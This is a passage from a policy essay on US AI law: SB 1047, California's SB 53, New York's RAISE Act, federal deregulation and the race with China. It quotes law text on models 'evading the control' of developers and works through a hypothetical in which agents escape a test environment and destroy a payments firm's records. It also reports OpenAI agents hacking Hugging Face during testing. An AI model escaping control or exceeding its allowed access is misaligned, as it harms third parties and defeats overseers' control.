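Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who supported the bill, disputed the veto's reasoning in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that a state cannot let companies develop dangerous systems and then rely on restricting their use, because it has no way to enforce those restrictions. Newsom also weakened his own objection about size a year later by signing SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on fewer companies. The two bills differ much more in what they require than in which models they cover.

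### What the experts kept

When Newsom announced the veto, he asked three academics to help the state develop an alternative. They were Li, who had opposed the bill; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Their working group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech.

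The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. It called for public disclosure by developers, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators, a system for reporting incidents, and thresholds that officials could adjust as the technology changed. Its principles did not include a shutdown requirement, a ban on releasing dangerous models, a new liability rule or a dedicated board.

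The group made the catastrophic-risk narrative easier for the governor to accept. Newsom had asked for evidence, so he could endorse a later bill without admitting that the veto had been a mistake. Li's role reassured people who had shared her objections. Supporting SB 1047 had meant accepting both a severe risk and a demanding remedy, but the experts proposed disclosure and incident reporting, which are ordinary tools in medicine and aviation. A legislator could support these while unsure how likely a catastrophe is, since one purpose of disclosure is to learn how large the risk is.

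The new law came only partly from the group's work. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, two months before the group's first draft, with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. He added most of the disclosure and reporting duties in July, after the final report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described the finished bill as an attempt to codify the group's recommendations. Legislators named the working group in the bill's findings and restated several of its principles.

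### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and described SB 1047 as a stricter version of it.

The term "critical harm" gave way to "catastrophic risk". In California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of three things:

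- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The statute requires both a large enough harm and one of these three actions, so a model that escapes from a laboratory and does nothing else has not realised a catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty and damage figures alongside the actions as if any single item were enough.

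SB 53's clause on evading control went further than SB 1047 in one way. The 2024 bill covered autonomous models only when their conduct resembled a crime, while SB 53 covers an escape that leads to enough harm whether or not it resembles one. The clause is similar to the one on escaping human control in Biden's executive order, but California's drafters left out the reference to deception, so nobody has to show how the model escaped.

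The casualty threshold changed during drafting. A California State Assembly committee analysis from mid-2025 put it at more than 100 people and mentioned compulsory audits from 2030. By September, according to an Assembly analysis of the late amendments, legislators had lowered the threshold to 50, which widened the definition of catastrophe. The signed law omits the audits, which had been the main outside check on companies' efforts to prevent a catastrophe.

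| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Those with models above 10^26 operations; most duties only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Level of harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage for some harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
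| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Developer sets out its own approach and must follow it |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Independent audit | Every year | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Whistleblowers protected | All employees and some contractors and advisers | Employees responsible for the most serious safety risks |
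| Penalties | Up to 10%, then 30%, of the cost of training computation, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these matters. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but cannot reject a framework for being weak.

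SB 53 is demanding about the models that large developers use internally, where the EU's rules may not apply. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from these models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Their frameworks must also cover the risk that such a model gets around the company's oversight.

The maximum penalty is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it. The EU can fine providers up to 3% of their annual revenue.

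### New York's bill and its replacement

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores, who helped write it, complained that companies had not kept their voluntary commitments. He told IAPP that the bill held them to "even less than what they promised".

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resembled SB 1047 more closely than SB 53 later did. It kept the term "critical harm", with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage, and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Its maximum penalties, $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, equal those SB 1047 would have set for the cheapest model it covered. It omitted SB 1047's shutdown requirement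 and annual audit. It also uses the phrase about evading the control of a developer or user, in a list of things that safety tests must examine.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article.

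| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Critical harm": 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | California's "catastrophic risk" |
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours for a narrower set of incidents |
| Penalties | Up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
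| Responsible body | Attorney general and homeland security division | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, with the attorney general able to sue |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The wording differs slightly, since California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York asks it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

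New York also requires large developers to file statements of ownership with its new office, name contacts for officials and pay the office's running costs. A company that does not file cannot legally develop or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement is closer to a licence than anything in SB 53, although companies can file without proving that their models are safe. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

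### One escape under four texts

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue spends $150 million training a model, using 2 × 10^26 operations. During an internal test, agents running on the model escape from the test environment, break into a payments company and destroy records and equipment worth $600 million. Nobody told them to do this, and nobody is hurt. Suppose also that the developer operates in both California and New York, and that each text is in force.

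Under SB 1047 this would be critical harm, because the damage exceeds $500 million and a human who did the same would be committing a crime. The company would have to report it within 72 hours. If a court found that the company had not taken reasonable care, the state could seek damages and a penalty of up to $15 million, which is 10% of the training cost.

The damage falls $400 million short of a catastrophe under SB 53. The law also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including any loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, but no one was hurt in this attack. The company would therefore have to report it only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

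The damage would also have fallen below the threshold for critical harm in New York's June 2025 bill. But the bill's definition of a reportable "safety incident" included autonomous behaviour that nobody had requested, if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended New York law copies California's narrower list of reportable incidents.

Small changes to the facts change the answer.

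| | $600 million, nobody hurt | $600 million, one person hurt | $1.2 billion, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Report in 72 hours; state may sue over the damage | Same | Same |
| SB 53 | No report unless the model deceived its developer | Report in 15 days | Report in 15 days |
| RAISE, June 2025 | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours |
| RAISE, 2026 | No report unless the model deceived its developer | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours |

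Even in the last column, California could penalise the company under SB 53 only for a failure such as reporting late, misleading the public or breaking its own framework, not for causing the damage itself.

### Filings and the first lawsuit

Frameworks and release reports are public. Anthropic, for example, published its SB 53 framework in December 2025, before the law took effect. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymised summary of incidents in 2027 at the earliest.

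The first public accusation of a breach came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Fortune that a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 sets such a low floor. The law only requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and describe it honestly. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

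The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July was a more serious test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED. No injuries or damage near $1 billion are known, so the attack most closely matches the first column of the table.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. Johnson reports in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) that the state also accuses the company of obstructing its inquiries by answering subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages.

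The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes. But under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, which he cannot do under SB 53. SB 1047 would also have let him do this.

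Bonta also rejected part of the loss-of-control narrative. His lawyers dismissed "science fiction fantasies of 'rogue' AI systems run amok" and argued that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. They still wrote of OpenAI's "loss of control", but they blamed the company's carelessness rather than the AI, and courts already know how to judge that kind of claim.

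### Did the narrative win?

Supporters of the catastrophic-risk narrative can point to real gains. The phrase "loss of control", which appeared in an open letter in 2023, is now in the laws of two large states, and developers must assess that danger inside their own laboratories. A company that adopts a safety policy for publicity and then ignores it now risks a penalty. New York's legislators were able to adopt California's definition of a catastrophe instead of arguing over what counts as one.

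The removed provisions matter more than those that were kept. The shutdown requirement, the audits, the ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and the liability for damage would have limited what a company could do, whatever its own policy said. The remaining provisions were close to existing practice. Legislators wrote in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". Much of the disclosure would therefore probably have happened without the law, although companies could have stopped it at any time.

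In his 2024 message vetoing the strong bill, Newsom accepted that catastrophe was possible, and he accepted it again when he signed the weak one in 2025. It is therefore also hard to blame the losses on a failure to convince officials of the danger. The difference was how much each bill would constrain the companies.

Lawmakers could still attach stricter duties to the definitions later. A 2026 New York State Senate bill would add outside verifiers to the RAISE Act, reviving some of the independent scrutiny proposed in SB 1047.

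## Losing the race: from manifestos to federal deregulation

The advocates behind SB 1047 and the open letters wanted AI developers to be more careful. A group of investors, writers and officials described that caution as the danger. Their view is also a risk narrative, with victims, villains and a moral, and by 2025 people who believed it were running federal AI policy.

### The case against caution

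Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, set out the argument in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023 (Andreessen, 2023). He begins by arguing that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. Whatever slows technology therefore also slows everything that growth pays for, including welfare and defence.

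AI matters most in this account because Andreessen thinks intelligence drives all other progress. He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, so he thinks any delay will let people die, which he calls "a form of murder". As a historical example, he blames the decline of nuclear power on the Precautionary Principle, the idea that people should hold back a technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He also argues that economic, cultural and military strength depend on technology, and that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals".

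In the manifesto, Andreessen lists ideas rather than people as enemies. They include "existential risk", but also "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", so he was rejecting the narrative about present harms as well as the one about extinction. The manifesto does not mention China, although four months earlier, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, he had called Chinese dominance in AI the greatest risk of all.

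The point about delay is serious, because if AI will speed up medicine, people will die during a pause who would otherwise have lived. But calling delay murder does not settle whether it is justified. That also depends on how many people haste might kill, and Andreessen gives no estimate. Suppose a one-year delay causes a million deaths and lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay would then prevent as many expected deaths as it causes (0.001 × 1,000,000,000, or one million). The disagreement is about these numbers, and in this example people should favour the delay only if they think it would reduce the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

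### From the manifesto to the Republican platform

Andreessen wrote in his manifesto that techno-optimism was "not a political philosophy". A Fortune column the next day was headlined *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023). Two weeks after the manifesto, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, which gave Andreessen's side a specific measure to oppose. Late in 2023, his firm said its partners would start giving money to candidates they saw as "advancing technology", according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024).

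On 5 July 2024 the firm published its political programme, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). It called bad government policy "the #1 threat" to technology start-ups and described American technological supremacy as "a first class political issue". The manifesto had set out hopes for 50 billion people and settlements on other planets, while the agenda argued for one interest group, start-ups, and presented them as victims.

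Republican Party leaders voted for the party's platform three days later, on 8 July, and delegates adopted it on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. The platform promised to repeal Biden's "dangerous" order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". On 16 July Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump on their podcast.

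The order of earlier events is evidence against the influence those dates suggest. Fortune (2024) reported that Trump began promising to cancel Biden's order soon after it was signed, so his pledge was months older than the agenda. The manifesto came before the pledge, but the platform uses none of the manifesto's distinctive language, and the platform's complaint about left-wing ideas was a standard Republican one.

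Horowitz said that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner, which is some evidence of access. On the podcast he read out the platform's promise and said "that sounds like a good plan to me", which sounds more like a supporter's approval than an author's. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a simpler explanation in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He called the promise an "unsurprising backlash" to Biden's attempt to make AI policy alone. Trump had also signed an order promoting American AI research in 2019, four years before the manifesto. The evidence that the manifesto influenced the platform is little more than timing, and Trump would probably have promised repeal without Andreessen.

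The investors also had reasons unrelated to China. They feared a Democratic proposal to tax the unrealised gains of very wealthy people, which Andreessen said would end venture capital. They objected to Biden's order partly because they thought it favoured their largest competitors. Andreessen warned that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", after the oil producers' cartel (Fortune, 2024). He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said to him in the spring of 2024 not to bother starting AI companies, because the government would allow only a few large ones (Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*).

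This account of private meetings comes from one participant. It doesn't match the order's text well, since the reporting duty applied only above 10^26 operations, more than any start-up was then using. Andreessen may have worried about the rules that would come next. Dave Karpf, who teaches at George Washington University, dismissed the whole agenda in Tech Policy Press as "just a VC wish list."

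The investors brought Trump a coalition whose members could support repealing Biden's order without agreeing about AI. Start-up founders could oppose the order because it might protect incumbents, conservatives because they thought it made AI left-wing, and foreign-policy hawks because it might help China. Trump's running mate, JD Vance, was a former venture capitalist who already shared the founders' concern. He told a Senate hearing in July 2024 that overregulation would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

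### The order and the Action Plan

Three days after cancelling Biden's order, Trump signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Executive Order 14179. The order made it American policy to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing", the economy and national security. Trump's platform had also promised "human flourishing". The shared phrase is good evidence that the order drew on the platform, and a president carrying out his own platform can be explained without hidden influence. The link to Andreessen is weaker, because his June 2023 essay used "global AI dominance" about China, and Trump had long used "dominance" when talking about energy.

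The order contained few rules. It told officials to find and undo anything done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy, and it gave three advisers 180 days to write an action plan, so the choice of advisers mattered. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became special adviser for AI and crypto. Michael Kratsios, who had worked on technology policy in Trump's first term and then at Scale AI, an AI company, ran the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, joined as senior policy adviser on AI. These appointments are stronger evidence than shared vocabulary, because the appointees could write the policy themselves. They also make the manifesto less important as a cause, since a president who hires investors will hear their views whether or not one of them has published a manifesto.

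The science office also asked the public for ideas in February 2025 and received more than 10,000 submissions. OpenAI asked for relief from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and argued that this would help America stay ahead of China. Anthropic asked for government testing of models for security risks and tighter controls on chip exports. The finished plan included something each company wanted. But this does not show that their requests influenced the plan, especially since officials had thousands of submissions to choose from and had already decided on their general direction.

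The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The House Republican Policy Committee summarised its three aims as accelerating innovation, building American infrastructure and leading in international AI diplomacy and security. Under the plan, agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and NIST, the federal standards agency, was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

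The plan kept some of the older warnings. It called for testing whether the most capable models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, screening orders of synthetic DNA, and researching how to understand and control AI systems. The first two measures had featured in Senate testimony and Biden's order in 2023. They could stay because an attack by a foreign enemy fits a story about national rivalry. Discrimination does not fit that story, and the plan treated efforts to prevent it as a source of ideological bias.

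### A Manhattan Project for AI

In June 2024, a month before the Republican platform, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made a different case for winning the race. His 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* argued that AI would soon match and then surpass human intelligence, and that the first country to get there would have a decisive military advantage. The essay presented the Chinese Communist Party as the main threat but also blamed careless American companies. Aschenbrenner predicted that these companies would leak their most important discoveries to China within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

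He wanted AI laboratories to have security fit for a bomber programme and expected the government to absorb them into a national project by 2027 or 2028, a remedy far from deregulation. The essay *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that he professed a strong belief in the private sector and a few pages later proposed what would be the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. He also kept part of the loss-of-control narrative. On his blog, For Our Posterity, he called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and wrote that "failure could easily be catastrophic".

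Fortune (2025) reported that policymakers and national security officials passed Aschenbrenner's essay around and that Ivanka Trump praised it on social media. An AI governance specialist told the magazine that the ideas were already common wisdom inside the AI labs and that Aschenbrenner had packaged them well. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with him at OpenAI, thought when he read the essay that "some general or national security person" would decide it required action.

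Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the risks of the relationship with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI). All twelve commissioners approved the report. They wanted Congress to let the government sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and to give the project a "DX rating", which puts defence orders at the front of the queue for scarce supplies.

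The commissioners defined AGI as systems that are "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are different standards, and a programme manager would need to know which one counted as success.

The timing and the comparison to the Manhattan Project are both consistent with Aschenbrenner's influence, since *Situational Awareness* discusses that project at length. But the Manhattan Project is probably the best-known government research project in American history, and people in Silicon Valley had been talking about one for AI for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea into the mainstream, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a project could be secured. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios (2025) that he had "put this idea on the table" and had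 told colleagues to expect surprises from China. He did not mention Aschenbrenner in the published interview. The essay may have made the proposal sound less eccentric to the other eleven commissioners, but no public record shows that it did.

The report gave the idea very little support. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* found no mention of AGI or a Manhattan Project elsewhere in the report's nearly 800 pages, although a whole chapter covers competition over technologies including AI. It suggested that some of the authors had inserted the recommendation as a way to test public reaction, which fits Kuiken's account that one member brought in the idea. Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong (2024)), a claim the report should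 have backed with evidence.

Congress did not create the programme. A year later, on 24 November 2025, Trump launched a different project, the Genesis Mission, described as a "historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025)).

| | *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | Commission's recommendation, November 2024 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
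|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Superintelligence before China | AGI, through a race to acquire it | Faster scientific discovery |
| Government's role | Absorbs the leading laboratories | Signs contracts with companies and gets priority for supplies | Runs a shared computing and data platform |
| Protection against theft | Security fit for a bomber programme | Not mentioned | Vetting, classification and cybersecurity rules |
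| Keeping AI under control | An unsolved problem | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The Genesis order never mentions AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into a platform, pick at least 20 research problems in fields such as fusion and biotechnology, and try to have the platform working on one of them within 270 days. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (Department of Energy, 2025) says the aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research. *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’* (Hendrix, 2025) traces the mission to a promise in the Action Plan to build the world's largest scientific datasets for AI. The order also gives an obvious reason for the Manhattan Project comparison, which is that the department and its laboratories grew out of that project.

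It is plausible but unproven that Aschenbrenner influenced the commission, and the commission and the Genesis Mission share little more than a metaphor. Aschenbrenner thought that securing the laboratories and controlling AI were essential to winning safely, but the commission left out both.

### Ninety-nine to one

Andreessen's side had more trouble with the states. A new president could cancel Biden's order, but not California's laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies while China moved ahead. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on new federal broadband money, so that it could stay in a budget bill.

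Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. State attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and groups representing children and musicians objected because many states already had laws on issues such as deepfakes. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with exceptions, then abandoned it when its wording still seemed to threaten those laws. In the early hours of 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

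The vote made senators look more united than they were. Cruz voted to remove the provision once the compromise had collapsed, and others who supported preemption of state laws had no reason to keep backing a provision that was going to lose. But the failure shows a limit to the race narrative. It had been enough for an executive order, which needed one signature. In Congress, members weighed it against the interests of particular people whom state laws already protected, and against Republicans' own attachment to states' rights. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and gave up in early December.

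Trump then acted alone. In the White House order of 11 December 2025 he declared that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He named one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force AI models to give false answers. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he gave officials several indirect ways to attack them:

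- the attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force to sue states;
- the Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws, and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of the remaining broadband money, as far as federal law allowed;
- the Federal Trade Commission had 90 days to explain when state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices;
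- the Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones;
- two White House advisers were to draft a preemption law for Congress, leaving child-safety laws and a few other subjects to the states.

The order's broadband condition closely resembles Cruz's proposal from June, which Congress rejected by 99 votes to 1. The order did not need a vote, but its version is narrower and more open to challenge in court.

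The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* reported that the firm was offering Congress ideas for a federal law within a week or so, with child protection and national security first, as the headline suggests. The firm's co-founder had earlier listed "trust and safety" among the names of a "demoralization campaign", but the firm was now using a safety argument, probably because the July vote had shown that Congress would not pass preemption without one.

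The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, and in March the White House published its recommendations for a law. The states mostly went ahead with their own AI laws. Within three weeks of Trump's order, New York's governor had signed the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 had taken effect. Both laws were obvious targets because they depend heavily on disclosure, and the order had told the Commerce Department to look for laws whose disclosure requirements violate the constitutional right to free speech. New York did weaken its law that winter, but the governor said this was to match California, and only the timing connects the change to Trump.

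AI companies and investors also applied pressure through election spending. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a political action committee with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light, national rules. Meta started its own committees for state elections. In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, who had helped to write the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Supporters of regulation raised money too, including $20 million that Anthropic gave to the group Public First Action in February 2026.

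Spending like this can influence even legislators who don't believe the race narrative. A politician who sees a colleague attacked may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. If a state legislature then drops a bill, an observer cannot tell from the result alone whether legislators were persuaded by the argument about China or feared a well-funded opponent.

### Rivalry as a reason to restrict

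The same narrative can support strict controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that they would help China's armed forces. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project also wanted more staff to enforce these controls and a task force to limit China's access to sensitive technology. Randall Schriver, its vice chair, told Axios that the timing of China's progress was "really quite helpful" because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

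People who agreed that America must win the AI race still disagreed about whether to sell AI chips to China. Nvidia, which sells most of these chips, argued that a ban would push Chinese companies to build their own, while sales would keep them dependent on American technology. Opponents replied that computing power was America's main advantage and that selling it would give up the lead. The Trump administration took both positions within a year. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue, and announced in December that it would permit sales of the more powerful H200.

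The defence bill for fiscal year 2026 shows the same division inside Congress. The Senate's version included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. Supporters said it would help American companies in the race, while Nvidia said it would harm American competitiveness. Negotiators left it out of the final law, along with a proposal to preempt state AI laws. Advocates had defended both proposals as ways to beat China, although the first would have added a federal restriction on industry and the second would have removed state restrictions.

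Trump's June 2026 order asks companies to let the government examine models with strong hacking abilities before release. It is another restriction that fits the rivalry frame, though it is voluntary. National rivalry is a reason to care about AI policy, but it doesn't determine which policy to choose, so officials can use it to justify whatever their allies, agencies or donors already want.

### Who controls the winner

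Critics of the race narrative object first to its evidence. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball asked why the commission thought AGI would give a decisive military advantage, when many of the military uses it described, such as autonomous drones, would not need AGI. He also doubted that America would win a race run by governments, because China could build enormous data centres within months and move all its chips into them, while American companies had to wait for electricity. Ball himself joined the administration's White House science office in 2025 and helped draft the Action Plan, which contained no Manhattan Project for AGI.

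Others worry that talk of a race creates one. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Fortune that the story "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy", because Chinese leaders who hear that America is racing have a reason to race as well. Some AI safety researchers felt that Aschenbrenner had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch. The hedge fund he launched alongside the essay was managing more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. Aaronson worried that "even if Leopold doesn't believe" in acceleration at all costs, people who do would use his essay. Aschenbrenner, Andreessen and Helberg all had investments or employers that stood to gain from a large American build-up, though that doesn't make their predictions wrong.

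In London in November 2023, then Vice President Kamala Harris said that she and Biden "reject the false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Defenders of the race narrative would answer that each new duty takes time, and that a rival accepting none will pull ahead. How much time depends on the duty. Publishing a safety plan the company has already written takes very little time compared with a six-month pause.

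The deepest disagreement came up when Axios asked Kuiken about the danger that people could lose control of AGI. He answered that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". That is a good answer if whoever builds AGI will be able to control it. But if no one can yet, as Bengio and Russell had warned senators in 2023, the winner's nationality gives much less protection, and arriving first leaves less time to solve the problem. Aschenbrenner had taken seriously both the loss of control and the danger of China winning, and concluded that America needed a lead large enough to use some of it for safety work, whereas the commission asked for a lead but did not say how it should be used.

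In principle, two rivals who both feared losing control of AI could agree to slow down together. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that the Trump administration has closed off this option, because treating technological primacy as a matter of national security lets it call any slowdown dangerous. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump rejected calls for such cooperation in October 2026, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. He also announced a voluntary accord with six American companies.

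## Algorithmic discrimination: from investigations to Colorado's AI law and its retreat

Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination was the only state law that President Trump named in his December 2025 order. The law grew out of its supporters' worries about software that already helped to decide who got a job, a loan or a flat, not out of fears about catastrophe. Their narrative began with measurements and is older than the open letters of 2023.

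### Two measurements

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Judges in several states saw such scores when they set bail or passed sentence. The reporters obtained scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who faced no new charges, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did face new charges, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

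Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that this was the wrong measure. A judge looking at a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, and that rate was similar for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants rated medium or high risk reoffended.

Both sides had their numbers right. Later in 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both standards when one group reoffends more often than the other. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 30 of 100 in group B. In each group the tool flags 60% of the reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. It then flags 50 people in group A, including 20 of the 50 who do not reoffend (40%). In group B it flags 30 people, including 12 of the 70 who do not reoffend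 (17%). Somebody has to decide which kind of error matters more. The data also record charges rather than crimes, so some of the difference between groups may come from policing.

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, left less room for argument. It tested gender-classification products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. The study did not test whether the products could identify a suspect, although people often cite it in debates about police use of facial recognition. A year later, Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested the three products and found error rates of 1.5% to 17% for darker-skinned women. The companies could fix much of this problem with better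 engineering, which was not true of the dispute over COMPAS.

### From the White House to Denver

In October 2022 the White House science office published the nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on measuring unfairness in algorithms, helped write it, so researchers in this field had direct access to the drafting.

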